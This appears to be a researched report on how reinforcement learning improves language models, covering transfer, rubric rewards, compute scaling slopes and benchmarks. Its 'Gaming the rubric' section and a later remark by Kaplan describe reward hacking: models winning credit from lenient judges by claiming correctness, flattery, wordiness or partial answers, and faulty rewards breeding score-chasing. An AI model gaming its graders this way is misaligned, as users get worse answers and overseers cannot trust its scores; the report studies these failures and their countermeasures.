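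Training can raise a model's score without teaching it a reasoning skill. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained a small Qwen model on 40 kinds of puzzle and tested whether it used its written reasoning. They cut the reasoning off at successive points and checked whether the model already favoured its final answer. On 19 of the 40 tasks, the reasoning mattered less to the answer after training. Where it mattered least, training the model to answer with no reasoning improved accuracy about as much as training it with reasoning. The model had apparently learned shortcuts for those puzzles, which are unlikely to help on other tasks.

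### From short tasks to long ones

Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025), in *h1*, made long problems out of short ones by chaining school word problems together. In one example, the model works out a babysitter's pay, uses the result to set the price of a wallet, and uses the answer to that problem in a third one about writing letters. They trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with equal computation and tested them on chains of different lengths. The table gives the percentage of chains solved:

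| Training | 1 problem | 2 problems | 3 problems | 5 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.8 | 35.1 | 20.1 | 3.6 |
| Single problems only | 86.8 | 37.1 | 21.4 | 3.9 |
| Chains of five only | 82.7 | 43.4 | 20.4 | 1.5 |
| Chains growing from one to five | 86.0 | 58.5 | 36.4 | 9.8 |

Training the model on single problems barely improved its performance on chains of problems, even chains of two. Training it only on chains of five didn't help it solve them, because it almost always failed and so received almost no reward. It improved only when the researchers started with single problems and lengthened the chains one problem at a time.

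If errors were independent, a model that solves 82.8% of single problems would solve 0.828², or 68.5%, of pairs. The untrained model solved about half that many. Motwani and colleagues therefore add a factor for each position in the chain:

$$s_j = p\,\sigma_j\,s_{j-1}$$

Here $s_j$ is the probability that everything is right up to problem *j*, *p* is the success rate on a single problem, and $\sigma_j$ is how reliably the model carries earlier results forward. For pairs, the figures in the table imply that $\sigma_2$ was 0.51 before training, 0.49 after practice on single problems and 0.79 after practice on growing chains. $\sigma_j$ also includes the effect of anything else that makes the later problem harder, such as the awkward numbers that chaining can produce.

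This seems to contradict Wang and colleagues' experiments with invented symbols, in which practice on single operations carried over to problems with up to five operations. The results probably differ because Wang's models began by getting many single steps wrong, so better steps alone could produce large gains, while Motwani and colleagues' model already got most steps right but failed to connect them.

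He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, report the same weakness in another setting. They trained some models on single operations, such as inserting a number into a list, and others on sequences of operations. Training on sequences improved both kinds of task. Training on single operations helped little or not at all with sequences that mixed insertions and deletions, and it helped least when a task split into branches whose results the model had to combine later. A small trial with software tools, in which some requests needed one function call and others several, showed the same pattern.

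They also derive a limit on what single-step skill can guarantee. For a task with *T* steps,

$$\Pr[\text{failure}] \le C_T\,\varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the error rate on single steps like those in training. The factor $C_T$ is at least *T*, and it grows if the long task produces situations that are rare in single-step practice. With 50 steps and an error rate of 1%, the guarantee is at best that the model fails no more than half the time. If the task produces situations that never occur in the practice, there is no guarantee, even for a model with perfect single-step scores.

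These results count against training only on short tasks and hoping the skill carries over to long ones, but they also suggest that chaining short problems together could help. Companies have plenty of short problems and can chain them automatically. Motwani and colleagues trained a model on increasingly long chains of school arithmetic problems, and its score on a propositional logic test rose from 22.9% to 47.1%. Ordinary training on the same kind of problem lowered the score to 12.4%. The model trained on chains also improved from 5.1% to 10.5% on the 2024 AIME and from 35.0% to 37.9% on questions about long documents. Its geometry score fell slightly.

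A chained problem still lists its steps in order, but much of the difficulty of a long project is working out what the steps are. The chains are also short compared with a day's work. *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026) tested models on workflows, though it trained them by imitation instead of reinforcement learning. After training on four-step workflows, a model completed all of the four-step workflows, 25% of the eight-step ones and none of the sixteen-step ones. If models have to train on long tasks to do them well, companies need long tasks that a model can replay, which are the scarcest kind of training task.

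### From checkable answers to judgment

The study by Yin and colleagues gives the clearest evidence on whether checkable training improves work that somebody has to judge, because they kept the training algorithm and the number of prompts fixed. They varied only the prompts and the source of the reward. One copy of the 4-billion-parameter model trained on 5,000 mathematics problems with an answer checker. Another trained on 5,000 open-ended chat requests, and a preference model, which had learned from human ratings which replies people like, scored its replies. Another combined the mathematics problems with the preference model. The last two columns give results on two tests in which a language model judges open-ended replies against those of another model:

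| Training | Mathematics (MATH500) | Coding (HumanEval) | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 26.5 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics, answer checker | 79.8 | 82.9 | 64.2 | 29.9 |
| Mathematics, preference model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 65.8 | 34.3 |
| Chat, preference model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 79.4 | 61.2 |

Mathematics training produced 71% of the gain that chat training did on Arena-Hard and 45% on AlpacaEval. This transfer is substantial, but it seems to level off. Another model, trained with a checker on 46 times as many questions from many fields, scored almost the same as the mathematics model on both tests. More checkable questions, even from more subjects, did not substitute for practice on open-ended requests. Chat training's lead shrank but remained when Yin and colleagues used a different judge, and it also remained when they adjusted for the length and formatting of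 answers.

Transfer in the other direction was stronger. The chat-trained model matched the mathematics-trained model on MATH500 and almost matched it in coding, though its training used no answer key and did not deliberately reward either skill. Yin and colleagues suggest that a good preference model may partly recognize correct reasoning. A simpler explanation for some of the gains in every row may be that a base model has never learned to act as an assistant, and almost any reinforcement learning teaches it to.

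The models in these experiments were small and wrote single replies, and writing a reply that a judge likes is a modest example of judgment. Deciding which of a client's two contradictory instructions matters more is a different skill, and nobody has run an equally well-controlled experiment on it.

### Training without an answer key

If training on checkable tasks carries over only partly to hard-to-check work, companies can try to reward that work directly. The method closest to exact checking uses a language model to check whether the trained model's answer means the same thing as a reference answer. This works for a chemistry question whose answer can be correctly phrased in several ways, but not for a business plan. A preference model can score any reply, but it gives a single overall number that is hard to inspect.

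A rubric is a list of written criteria for one particular request, and a language model acting as judge decides which of them a response meets. Douglas's example of doctors who wrote marking criteria for medical questions was a rubric. With weights $w_k$, and $g_k$ equal to 1 if the response meets criterion *k* and 0 if it doesn't, the reward is

$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k\,g_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Suppose a rubric for a question about a child's fever gives 5 points for naming the warning signs, 3 for saying when to call a doctor and 2 for plain language. A response that meets the first and last criteria earns 7 of the 10 points, a score of 0.7. The rest of the training is unchanged. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes systems that write rubrics automatically from web pages. It also describes one experiment in which a mix of checkable problems and rubric-marked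 questions worked better than either alone.

Training with rubrics can raise a model's scores on rubrics written by other people. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 12,500 medical prompts and tracked its score on HealthBench, a separate test with rubrics written by physicians. With an accurate judge supplying the reward, the score was still rising when training ended. But the improvement may be shallow. In a small run in *Autorubric* (2026), responses with full marks rose from 21 to 30 out of 81, but style, phrasing and format improved most, and some factual criteria remained unmet.

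### Gaming the rubric

Reward hacking limits how far this extension can go, and Mahmoud and colleagues measured how much of it rubric training produces. They trained one version of their model with a weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, three much stronger models reviewed the criteria that the training judge had newly credited. With the weaker judge on medical prompts, the share of these that all three reviewers rejected rose from 39% to 65%. The trained model's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while its training reward kept rising.

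The weaker judge often gave credit for a two-part criterion when the response met only one part, or inferred a claim that the response never made. The better judge made these mistakes about a seventh as often, and the share that the panel rejected stayed between 15% and 21%.

Using a better judge did not correct the flaws in the rubric. The panel preferred the model trained with the better judge to its untrained version on 85.8% of medical prompts when it could see the rubric, but preferred the untrained version on 78.4% when it judged overall quality without the rubric. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

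Mahmoud and colleagues trace this to what rubrics reward. In their rubrics, about 90% of the weight went to including something and under 9% to avoiding something. A rubric writer can easily list the facts that a good answer should contain, but can't list every way in which an answer might mislead or ramble. Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that this explanation rests on correlations. Answers also don't always get longer. In *Autorubric*'s run, they became a third shorter.

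*OPD Before RL* (2026) reports a cruder trick, in which some responses earn credit merely by claiming to be correct. According to *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), training can exploit model judges' bias toward such claims, as well as toward flattery and wordiness.

Researchers have tried several countermeasures:

- *OPD Before RL* has the judge quote the passage that meets each criterion.
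- *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes a random part of the rubric at each step, so that the model never trains twice against the same list.
- *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty rubrics before training begins. It also describes earlier work that combines several reward models, so that a response has to satisfy all of them.
- Mahmoud and colleagues propose a way to tell when to stop. They have the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measure how probable it finds those answers without the rubric. In their runs this measure peaked within 100 steps of the point at which the panel's scores did.

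Using a more accurate judge is the countermeasure with the clearest measured benefit. It cut the loss of overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. But even in science, where the loss was smaller, the trained model won only 37.6% of comparisons with its untrained version when the panel judged without a rubric. The models were small, and the panel consisted of language models, though its decisions on individual criteria agreed with human experts about as well as experts agree with one another.

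User reports about OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra describe a similar problem. Zvi Mowshowitz, who collected reactions after its release, considers it very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, but poor at working out what the user wanted. A team of 30 at the media company Every tried it on their own work, and nobody switched back to it. They found its writing worse than before and said it stopped too early on coding projects. Some people with hard technical problems were delighted, including one whose mathematics project had been stuck for two months with another model. Sam Altman conceded that OpenAI had more to do to make the new models "nice to work with". These are impressions from a self-selected group, and OpenAI hasn't disclosed enough about the training for outsiders to attribute the problem to model judges. But they match what one would expect from the experiments if a company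 relied heavily on such judges.

### Robots and unfamiliar games

Anthropic reported in November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 could control physical robots on tasks for which it had no explicit training. In the passages that Mowshowitz quotes, the company describes the model using robots to solve a puzzle cube, unscrew a bottle cap and draw a picture, and calls its skill a substantial improvement over earlier Claude models. On RoboDojo, a test in which the model steers a simulated two-armed robot using camera images, Fable 5.2 beat the other leading models that ran with the same software, as well as most systems built specifically to control robots.

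If this skill came from training on code, mathematics and office software, it would be far more transfer than any of the academic experiments found. But establishing transfer requires knowing what the training left out, and Anthropic hasn't published a list of its training environments. A model with no explicit training on a task may still have practised similar tasks in other simulators, or learned from programs that control robots. The improvement over earlier Claude models may also come partly from different training text and images, not just from reasoning training. The academic experiments have known training data, but they test small models rather than a leading one like Anthropic's.

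The ARC-AGI puzzles reduce this problem because the organizers report top scores only on tasks they haven't published (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). In the first two versions, a solver sees a few examples of coloured grids before and after a change, infers the rule and applies it to a new grid. According to the same paper, people with no special training can solve every task in the second version. GPT-6.2 Astra scores 95.8% on that version. ARC-AGI-3, the latest version with results, consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal.

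ARC Prize, the organization that runs the tests, reports ARC-AGI-3 scores under two conditions. In the standard one, the model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. In the other, the developer's own software also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long sessions. The scores, in percent, differ a great deal:

| | Standard | Developer's software |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |
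| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 97.7 |

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported a similar effect for an earlier model. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% with OpenAI's software even with the reasoning setting at "none". The software can only preserve and condense what the model has worked out, much as human players remember what they tried a minute earlier, so the result is better evidence for a memory bottleneck than for TNW's claim that the software outperformed the reasoning.

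ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. It did this by writing down each game's rules in its own shorthand. This supports the optimists' reply to Patel about inefficient learning, because a model that took millions of attempts to train then learned unfamiliar games in fewer actions than people typically needed.

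Secret test games rule out memorized solutions but not training on similar games, which a company can generate in large numbers once it has seen the published examples. OpenAI and Anthropic haven't disclosed whether they trained on such games. If they did, the scores show transfer to new games of a familiar type, which is much closer to what the academic experiments found. The games also have exact rules and a goal that a program can check, so even a perfect score wouldn't show whether the model can judge what a client wants.

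## Measurements of what more training compute buys

The experiments on added abilities and transfer mostly used small models and short training runs. The leading companies can afford far larger models and far longer runs, so the case for scaling also depends on how much each increase in RL compute improves a model and what that increase costs. Toby Ord of the University of Oxford argued in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025) that the returns are poor and that the period of cheap growth was nearly over. He based most of the argument on charts that OpenAI had published.

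### Two slopes in OpenAI's charts

When OpenAI announced o1, it published two charts of the model's AIME score, one plotted against RL compute and the other against inference compute. Increasing RL compute roughly 100-fold raised the score from about 33% to about 66%, while a similar increase in inference compute raised it from about 20% to about 80%.

Percentage points are a poor unit for comparing the two, since a gain of five points means much more at 90% than at 50%. Odds, the number of successes per failure, work better. A score of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, and 80% is odds of 4 to 1, so the extra inference compute multiplied the odds by 16. The extra RL compute took them from about 1 to 2 to about 2 to 1, which multiplied them by four. On the log-odds scale, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), the two gains are

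$$\ln 4 - \ln\tfrac{1}{4} = 2.77 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \ln 2 - \ln\tfrac{1}{2} = 1.39$$

The slope for RL compute is half the slope for inference compute. Ten times more inference compute multiplies the odds by four, while ten times more RL compute doubles them. Doubling the odds through inference takes √10, or about 3.2, times more compute. Ord's rule of thumb is therefore that a tenfold increase in RL compute has the same effect as a threefold increase in inference compute, and a 10,000-fold increase has the same effect as a hundredfold one.

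A later OpenAI chart covers a wider range, a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute from early versions of o1 to the finished o3. Over that range, the AIME score rose from about 26% to 88%. The odds of a correct answer therefore rose by a factor of 21, or 2.1 for each tenfold increase in compute, which fits the rule well. Because o3 had ten times o1's RL compute, the rule also predicts that o1 needs about three times as many tokens to reach the same score. Ord found roughly that ratio, and found it again between o3 and GPT-5 on tests of programming and science. The GPT-5 comparison is weaker evidence, because it supports the rule only if GPT-5 had another tenfold increase in RL compute, and OpenAI hasn't said that it did.

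### The price of the next factor of ten

A company pays for training once but pays for longer reasoning every time somebody uses the model. More RL compute can therefore be a bargain even at half the slope, as long as it is a small part of the training bill. Ord's example starts with RL compute at 1% of the compute spent on text prediction. Raising it tenfold takes total training compute from 1.01 units to 1.10, an increase of 9%. Once the two are equal, the same tenfold increase takes the total from 2 units to 11, which is 5.5 times as much. The last column applies Ord's slope to a model that scored 50% before the first increase:

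| RL compute, relative to text prediction | Total training compute multiplied by | Score afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1% to 10% | 1.09 | 67% |
| 10% to 100% | 1.8 | 80% |
| 100% to 1,000% | 5.5 | 89% |
| 1,000% to 10,000% | 9.2 | 94% |

Ord estimated that companies had raised RL compute about a millionfold by late 2025 while at most doubling their total training compute. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4, released in July 2025, had already used as much compute for RL as for pretraining, and Ord thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably not far behind. He expected perhaps "another jump or two" in reasoning ability beyond GPT-5 before further increases became too expensive. After that, companies would have to rely on longer reasoning for most of their progress, which would raise the cost of running the models by orders of magnitude.

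Ord estimates that RL compute would have to grow another millionfold to produce an advance as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. For the data center that trained Grok 4, this would mean replacing every chip with five new data centers of the same size and using five years of the world's electricity. This estimate deserves less weight than the slopes because it depends on three further assumptions. Ord assumes that the advance took 100 times more training compute, that this is worth 1,000 times more inference compute, and that RL needs twice as many factors of ten as inference does. One of the two studies behind the second assumption was about board games. If 100 times more inference compute were enough, RL compute would have to grow only 10,000-fold.

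### Better reasoning or just more of it

Ord had earlier tried to separate two effects of reasoning training. It makes a model better at using a given number of tokens, and it enables the model to make good use of many more. *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025) compares Anthropic's Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model, with the earlier model that Ord assumes it came from. He estimated what Sonnet 3.7 would have scored using only as many tokens as the earlier model and attributed the rest of the improvement to longer reasoning:

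| Test | Gain at equal length, points | Gain from longer reasoning, points | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard contest mathematics (MATH level 5) | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

The reasoning was up to 30 times as long, so a user who wanted the full improvement paid up to 30 times as much. Two researchers at Epoch AI, a group that measures trends in AI, had used the same data to put the split closer to half and half. They compared the earlier model to Sonnet 3.7 with thinking switched off. Ord objects that even with thinking off, Sonnet 3.7 wrote about twice as much as the earlier model.

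The larger part of the gain, attributed to inference, is also partly due to training, because the earlier model couldn't have used 30 times as many tokens productively. The distinction between training and inference matters to an employer mainly because it affects price. An AI worker that needs long reasoning for every decision may still be cheaper than a person, but its cost per task doesn't fall as more people use it.

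### Little information per attempt

In an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Ord suggests that the slope is shallow because reinforcement learning provides much less information per token than text prediction. Late in training on text prediction, a model still learns about three bits from each token. In 2025, an attempt at a contest problem took more than 10,000 tokens and produced one right-or-wrong verdict, which carries at most one bit. For the longest software tasks that o3 could complete about half the time, Ord guesses a million tokens per attempt, which would make the information available per token about three million times smaller than in text prediction.

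Most verdicts convey less than the one-bit maximum. If the model succeeds with probability *p*, a verdict conveys on average

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. That is a full bit when *p* is one half, 0.47 bits at 10% and 0.08 bits at 1%. The tasks a model most needs to learn, long ones that it almost always fails, are therefore the ones that teach it least per token.

Ord notes that these are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that a model may fall well short of them in text prediction too. A reward that gives partial credit can convey more than one bit. Information also varies in value, since knowing whether a program works is worth much more than knowing the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board. The argument makes slow learning unsurprising, but it can't be used to predict a slope.

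Ord suspects that the drawback will be narrowness. DeepMind's early game-playing systems became superhuman at one Atari game at a time, and practice on one usually impeded learning another. Text prediction, by contrast, taught models about thousands of subjects that nobody had specifically targeted. Ord therefore expects reasoning training to produce deep ability in the fields companies choose and fewer unexpected gains outside them. Yang and colleagues' experiments fit this expectation for logic and puzzles, but less well for mathematics.

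### What the charts leave open

The slope for inference compute has reasonably broad support, because Ord finds about the same slope for Sonnet 3.7 and for several OpenAI models on the first ARC-AGI puzzles. The slope for RL compute is based on two charts, both from OpenAI and both for the same mathematics contest. OpenAI has not published such curves for coding or office work. Ord argues that rival companies can't be doing notably better because their models are about as good as OpenAI's, but their slopes could still be quite different if the companies started from different base models.

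A more serious limitation is that a training curve only shows what happens when a company runs the same algorithm for longer, on much the same problems, starting from the same base model. Companies change all three between models.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, measured how much the method matters. Working mainly at Meta, they spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours training models on mathematics problems and tested them on 1,000 problems they had held back. They describe the average success rate *R* after an amount of compute *C* with an S-shaped curve:

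$$R_C = R_0 + (A - R_0)\,\frac{1}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

$R_0$ is the starting rate and *A* is the ceiling. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half its possible gain, and *B* sets how steeply the rate climbs. If *B* is 1, for example, the model has made 50% of the gain at $C_{\text{mid}}$, 91% at ten times that compute and 99% at a hundred times.

Ord's straight line is the special case of this formula in which the starting rate is zero and the ceiling is 100%. The odds of success then equal $(C/C_{\text{mid}})^B$, so *B* is 0.30 if the odds double with every tenfold increase in compute and 0.60 if they quadruple. ScaleRL, the best method in Khatri and colleagues' study, had an estimated ceiling of 61% for a model with 8 billion parameters. By Ord's rule, with the odds doubling, about 23 times more compute would raise 61% to 80%, but according to the fitted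 curve no amount would be enough.

The ceiling moved when the researchers changed the method, which weakens the case that this kind of training is a dead end. Some choices, such as the order of the problems and how the algorithm normalized the advantages, mainly affected efficiency, but others raised the ceiling. Replacing the loss function of DAPO, the openly published training system, raised it by a large margin. Doing the model's final calculation in more precise arithmetic raised it from 52% to 61%, because the software that generated the attempts and the software that trained the model on them had been computing slightly different probabilities. It would have been hard to tell from the less precise version's curve that rounding was limiting it. Some methods that looked better with little compute had lower ceilings.

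The base model mattered even more. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated) points out that a larger Llama model overtook the 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth as much RL compute. Better text prediction can therefore improve the results of reasoning training, even if that training stays the same.

Khatri and colleagues fitted a curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run, and it closely predicted the next 50,000. But that is an extrapolation by a factor of two, and the argument about replacing workers depends on extrapolating by a factor of a hundred or more. More compute in these runs also meant more passes over the same set of about 53,000 problems, so part of the ceiling may come from the model running out of things to learn from them. A company that added new problems along with compute might see a different curve.

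*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) made similar predictions and found that their reliability depended on the tasks the model trained on and the field the test covered. It also proves that, under simplifying assumptions, an S-curve and a straight line against the logarithm of compute each approximate parts of the same training process. Steady improvement over a stretch of training is therefore weak evidence of where performance will level off.

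### The slowdown that forecasters expected

In 2025, before Ord wrote, Epoch AI estimated that the rapid growth in RL compute might have to slow within a year. OpenAI had raised RL compute tenfold between o1 and o3, which came out four months apart. If tenfold increases continued every three to five months, RL compute would catch up with the largest training runs and could then grow only as fast as training compute in general, about fourfold a year.

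The forecast's starting point was uncertain. Epoch AI put DeepSeek-R1's RL compute at about 20% of the compute DeepSeek had used for text prediction, while Khatri and colleagues give 3.75% for R1-Zero. The discrepancy barely affects the forecast, because RL compute that grows tenfold every four months grows fivefold in about three months.

Combining this forecast with Ord's slope suggests how sharp the slowdown could be. Three tenfold increases in training compute in a year would multiply the odds of success by eight, raising a 50% score to 89%, whereas a fourfold increase would multiply them by about 1.5, raising the same score to 60%. Epoch AI was less definite. It warned that suitable problems might run out and that skills might not spread beyond mathematics and coding, but also noted that reasoning models could keep improving quickly if better data and algorithms had driven most of their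 progress.

### What happened in 2026

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, concluded that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

The companies kept the relevant figures secret until November, when OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Pretraining loss measures how badly a base model predicts text, so lower is better, and reasoning training plays no part in it. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, responded with the same kind of data for Claude in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026).

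The figures for older models show how much reasoning training had contributed. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports Kaplan's comparison of four OpenAI models on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
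| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

Epoch AI found that after the first reasoning models appeared, the best scores on its public index rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 a year for models without reasoning training. OpenAI's score rose 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, with almost no change in how well the base model predicted text. It rose only 10 points with GPT-4.5, which had a better base model but no comparable reasoning training. These scores include the benefit of longer reasoning, so they don't contradict Ord's claim about where the gains came from.

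In 2026 the base models began to improve again. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's loss hardly differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and then fell steeply from GPT-5.3 onwards. Ord suspects that the curve's shape is a measurement artifact, but Mowshowitz doubts it. Claude's curve has a similar bend. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) ("Anthropic makes a rare disclosure of its loss curve"), a Chinese account of Kaplan's post, gives a loss of 0.279 for three successive Sonnet models up to February 2025, 0.250 for a model from April 2026 and 0.237 for Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic has released. The two companies measure loss on different text, so their figures can't be compared, but it is also less likely that one faulty test set produced both bends.

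Pachocki reports that OpenAI's models started producing groundbreaking mathematics once the company moved to a base model with a loss of about 0.76. He describes reinforcement learning as one of several ways to bring out abilities that a base model already has, which is close to the sharpening hypothesis. If he is right, the year's most impressive results needed better text prediction as well as reasoning training, and more reasoning training on the base models of 2024 might not have produced them. However, loss and ability are only loosely related. 机器之心 reports that METR observed OpenAI's loss falling four to ten times faster since early 2026, without a comparable acceleration in the capability index.

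Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that were the best in the world, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Kaplan writes that most of the growth in capability has come from better algorithms, and that total training compute has become a poor guide to capability. He thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ operations in a single training run.

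Ord estimated that models of o3's generation used about 10²⁵ operations for text prediction. If that is roughly right for Anthropic too, most of its 2026 models used less than ten times as much across all stages of training. On Ord's slope, a tenfold increase in RL compute doubles the odds. Claude improved by far more than that, so most of the improvement must have come from factors that his charts hold constant.

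Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that developers need about one-sixth as much training compute each year to reach the same capability. Two years of this progress are equivalent to about a 36-fold increase in training compute.

Kaplan's account has weaknesses as evidence. He was arguing against OpenAI's proposal for a limit based on pretraining loss, and outsiders can't check Anthropic's figures. "Better algorithms" also covers improvements to text prediction, reinforcement learning and training data, and he doesn't say how much each contributed. He still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all consume it. Anthropic's spending is consistent with this. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) calculates that at least $5.9 billion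 of the company's $8.95 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use.

The same accounts weaken Ord's forecast about running costs. He assumed that companies spend more on serving customers than on training, and expected the cost of each use to climb steeply. Serving customers took at most 27% of Anthropic's compute spending in that half-year, and cost 2.3 times as much as a year earlier, while revenue grew 14-fold. Anthropic says a typical task cost about 40% less with Opus 5.5 than with Opus 5. Cheaper computation per token explains some of this. The totals also understate demand, because Anthropic could not have served all the customers who wanted access. But the price of using the models did not grow by orders of magnitude.

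Growth in RL compute may well have slowed, as Epoch AI forecast, since no company can raise a large part of its budget tenfold every four months. The leading companies haven't published the figures that would confirm this. Epoch AI's caveat about data and algorithms proved at least as important as the forecast. Ord's slope may still describe how much a company gains by running the same method for longer. His broader conclusion, that the industry might be losing its ability to turn compute into intelligence, has not held up, because companies spent much of their compute on finding better methods.

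### The supply and cost of environments

More RL compute is useful only if the model has enough environments to train in. A company that increases its RL compute tenfold must either build many more environments or repeat the old ones, and repetition leads towards the kind of ceiling that Khatri and colleagues measured.

In Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up*, published in September 2025, Ryan Greenblatt estimated how much AI companies might spend on RL environments. OpenAI was then spending perhaps $30 billion a year and Anthropic about $6 billion. Greenblatt thought a company could reasonably put 5% of its spending into environments, which could come to $1 billion. That would buy 10 million environments at $100 each (roughly the cost of an hour of a decent software engineer's time), 1 million at $1,000, or 100,000 at $10,000.

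The other expense is the compute for training in the environments. Greenblatt assumed 100 to 1,000 attempts at a hard software task, at $0.10 to $1 per attempt, or $10 to $1,000 per environment. He suggested that a company should be willing to spend about as much on building an environment as on training in it. By that standard, the $10,000 environment is too expensive unless the company can reuse it, and companies do reuse environments to train later models.

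A commenter on the Redwood Research post thought the compute estimate was 10 to 100 times too low, because a training run might take 100 steps with about 100 attempts in each. That would be right if all the attempts were at the same task, but a training step normally covers many tasks. Cheng and colleagues' runs had 200 steps, each with 512 problems and 16 attempts per problem, which works out to about 34 attempts at each of 48,000 problems. Agents may need more practice on harder tasks, though Greenblatt's range already allows for 30 times as much.

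On these figures, the main limit in software engineering was finding people who could build good environments quickly enough, not money. Greenblatt was sceptical of the argument that earlier training used poor environments and that progress would jump once companies had decent ones. He reasoned that companies had been improving their environments throughout 2024 and 2025, so the trend already included the benefit, and they would have to keep improving them just to stay on it. Progress did exceed the earlier trend in 2026, but no public evidence shows that better environments were the reason.

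Greenblatt also guessed that human engineers need a few days to build a good new class of environment, and that models would need about three more years before they could do this reliably with little help. Mollick was already reporting weeks of guided work from models in September 2026, so the three-year guess now looks too cautious, at least for software environments. Easier programming does not help with work whose results depend on a jury or a market, because writing the program was never the hard part of simulating them.

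Using more environments also makes their quality harder to control. Anthropic trains in thousands of environments, according to 机器之心's account of Kaplan's post. (Greenblatt's much larger numbers probably count individual tasks, many of which can share one environment.) Kaplan warns that intensive training can turn a single badly designed reward into a general tendency to chase scores, and he links some of Anthropic's recent safety incidents to faulty environments. If a company uses models to write millions of environments, it also has to find the faulty ones before another model learns to exploit them.

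## How benchmark scores and time horizons are read as evidence

Ord's slopes, the ceilings that Khatri and colleagues fitted and the capability scores that Kaplan published all come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark score measures a model's performance on those tasks. Using it as evidence about jobs requires several assumptions. The tasks have to be representative of the work. The developer must not have trained the model specially for the test, or for something so similar that the score is weak evidence of its other abilities. The model also has to succeed repeatedly, and in the messier conditions of most work.

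The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) describes optimists treating a chart from the evaluation group METR as a sign that AGI is close, people worried about safety taking it as a warning of catastrophe, and chief executives changing their strategies because of it. The chart covers only programming and AI research, and it doesn't measure how many jobs AI can do. It still deserves the most attention of any benchmark here, because it tracks how large a piece of work a model can finish, which an employer would want to know.

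### How METR measures a time horizon

Ordinary benchmarks stop distinguishing between the best models once their scores approach the maximum. Lee describes how this happened to MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge from 2020. GPT-3 scored 43.9% and GPT-4 scored 86.4%. From 2024, the best models all scored between 88% and 93%, because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors. Developers then moved on to harder tests, but nobody could say how 13% on a new test compared with 90% on the old one.

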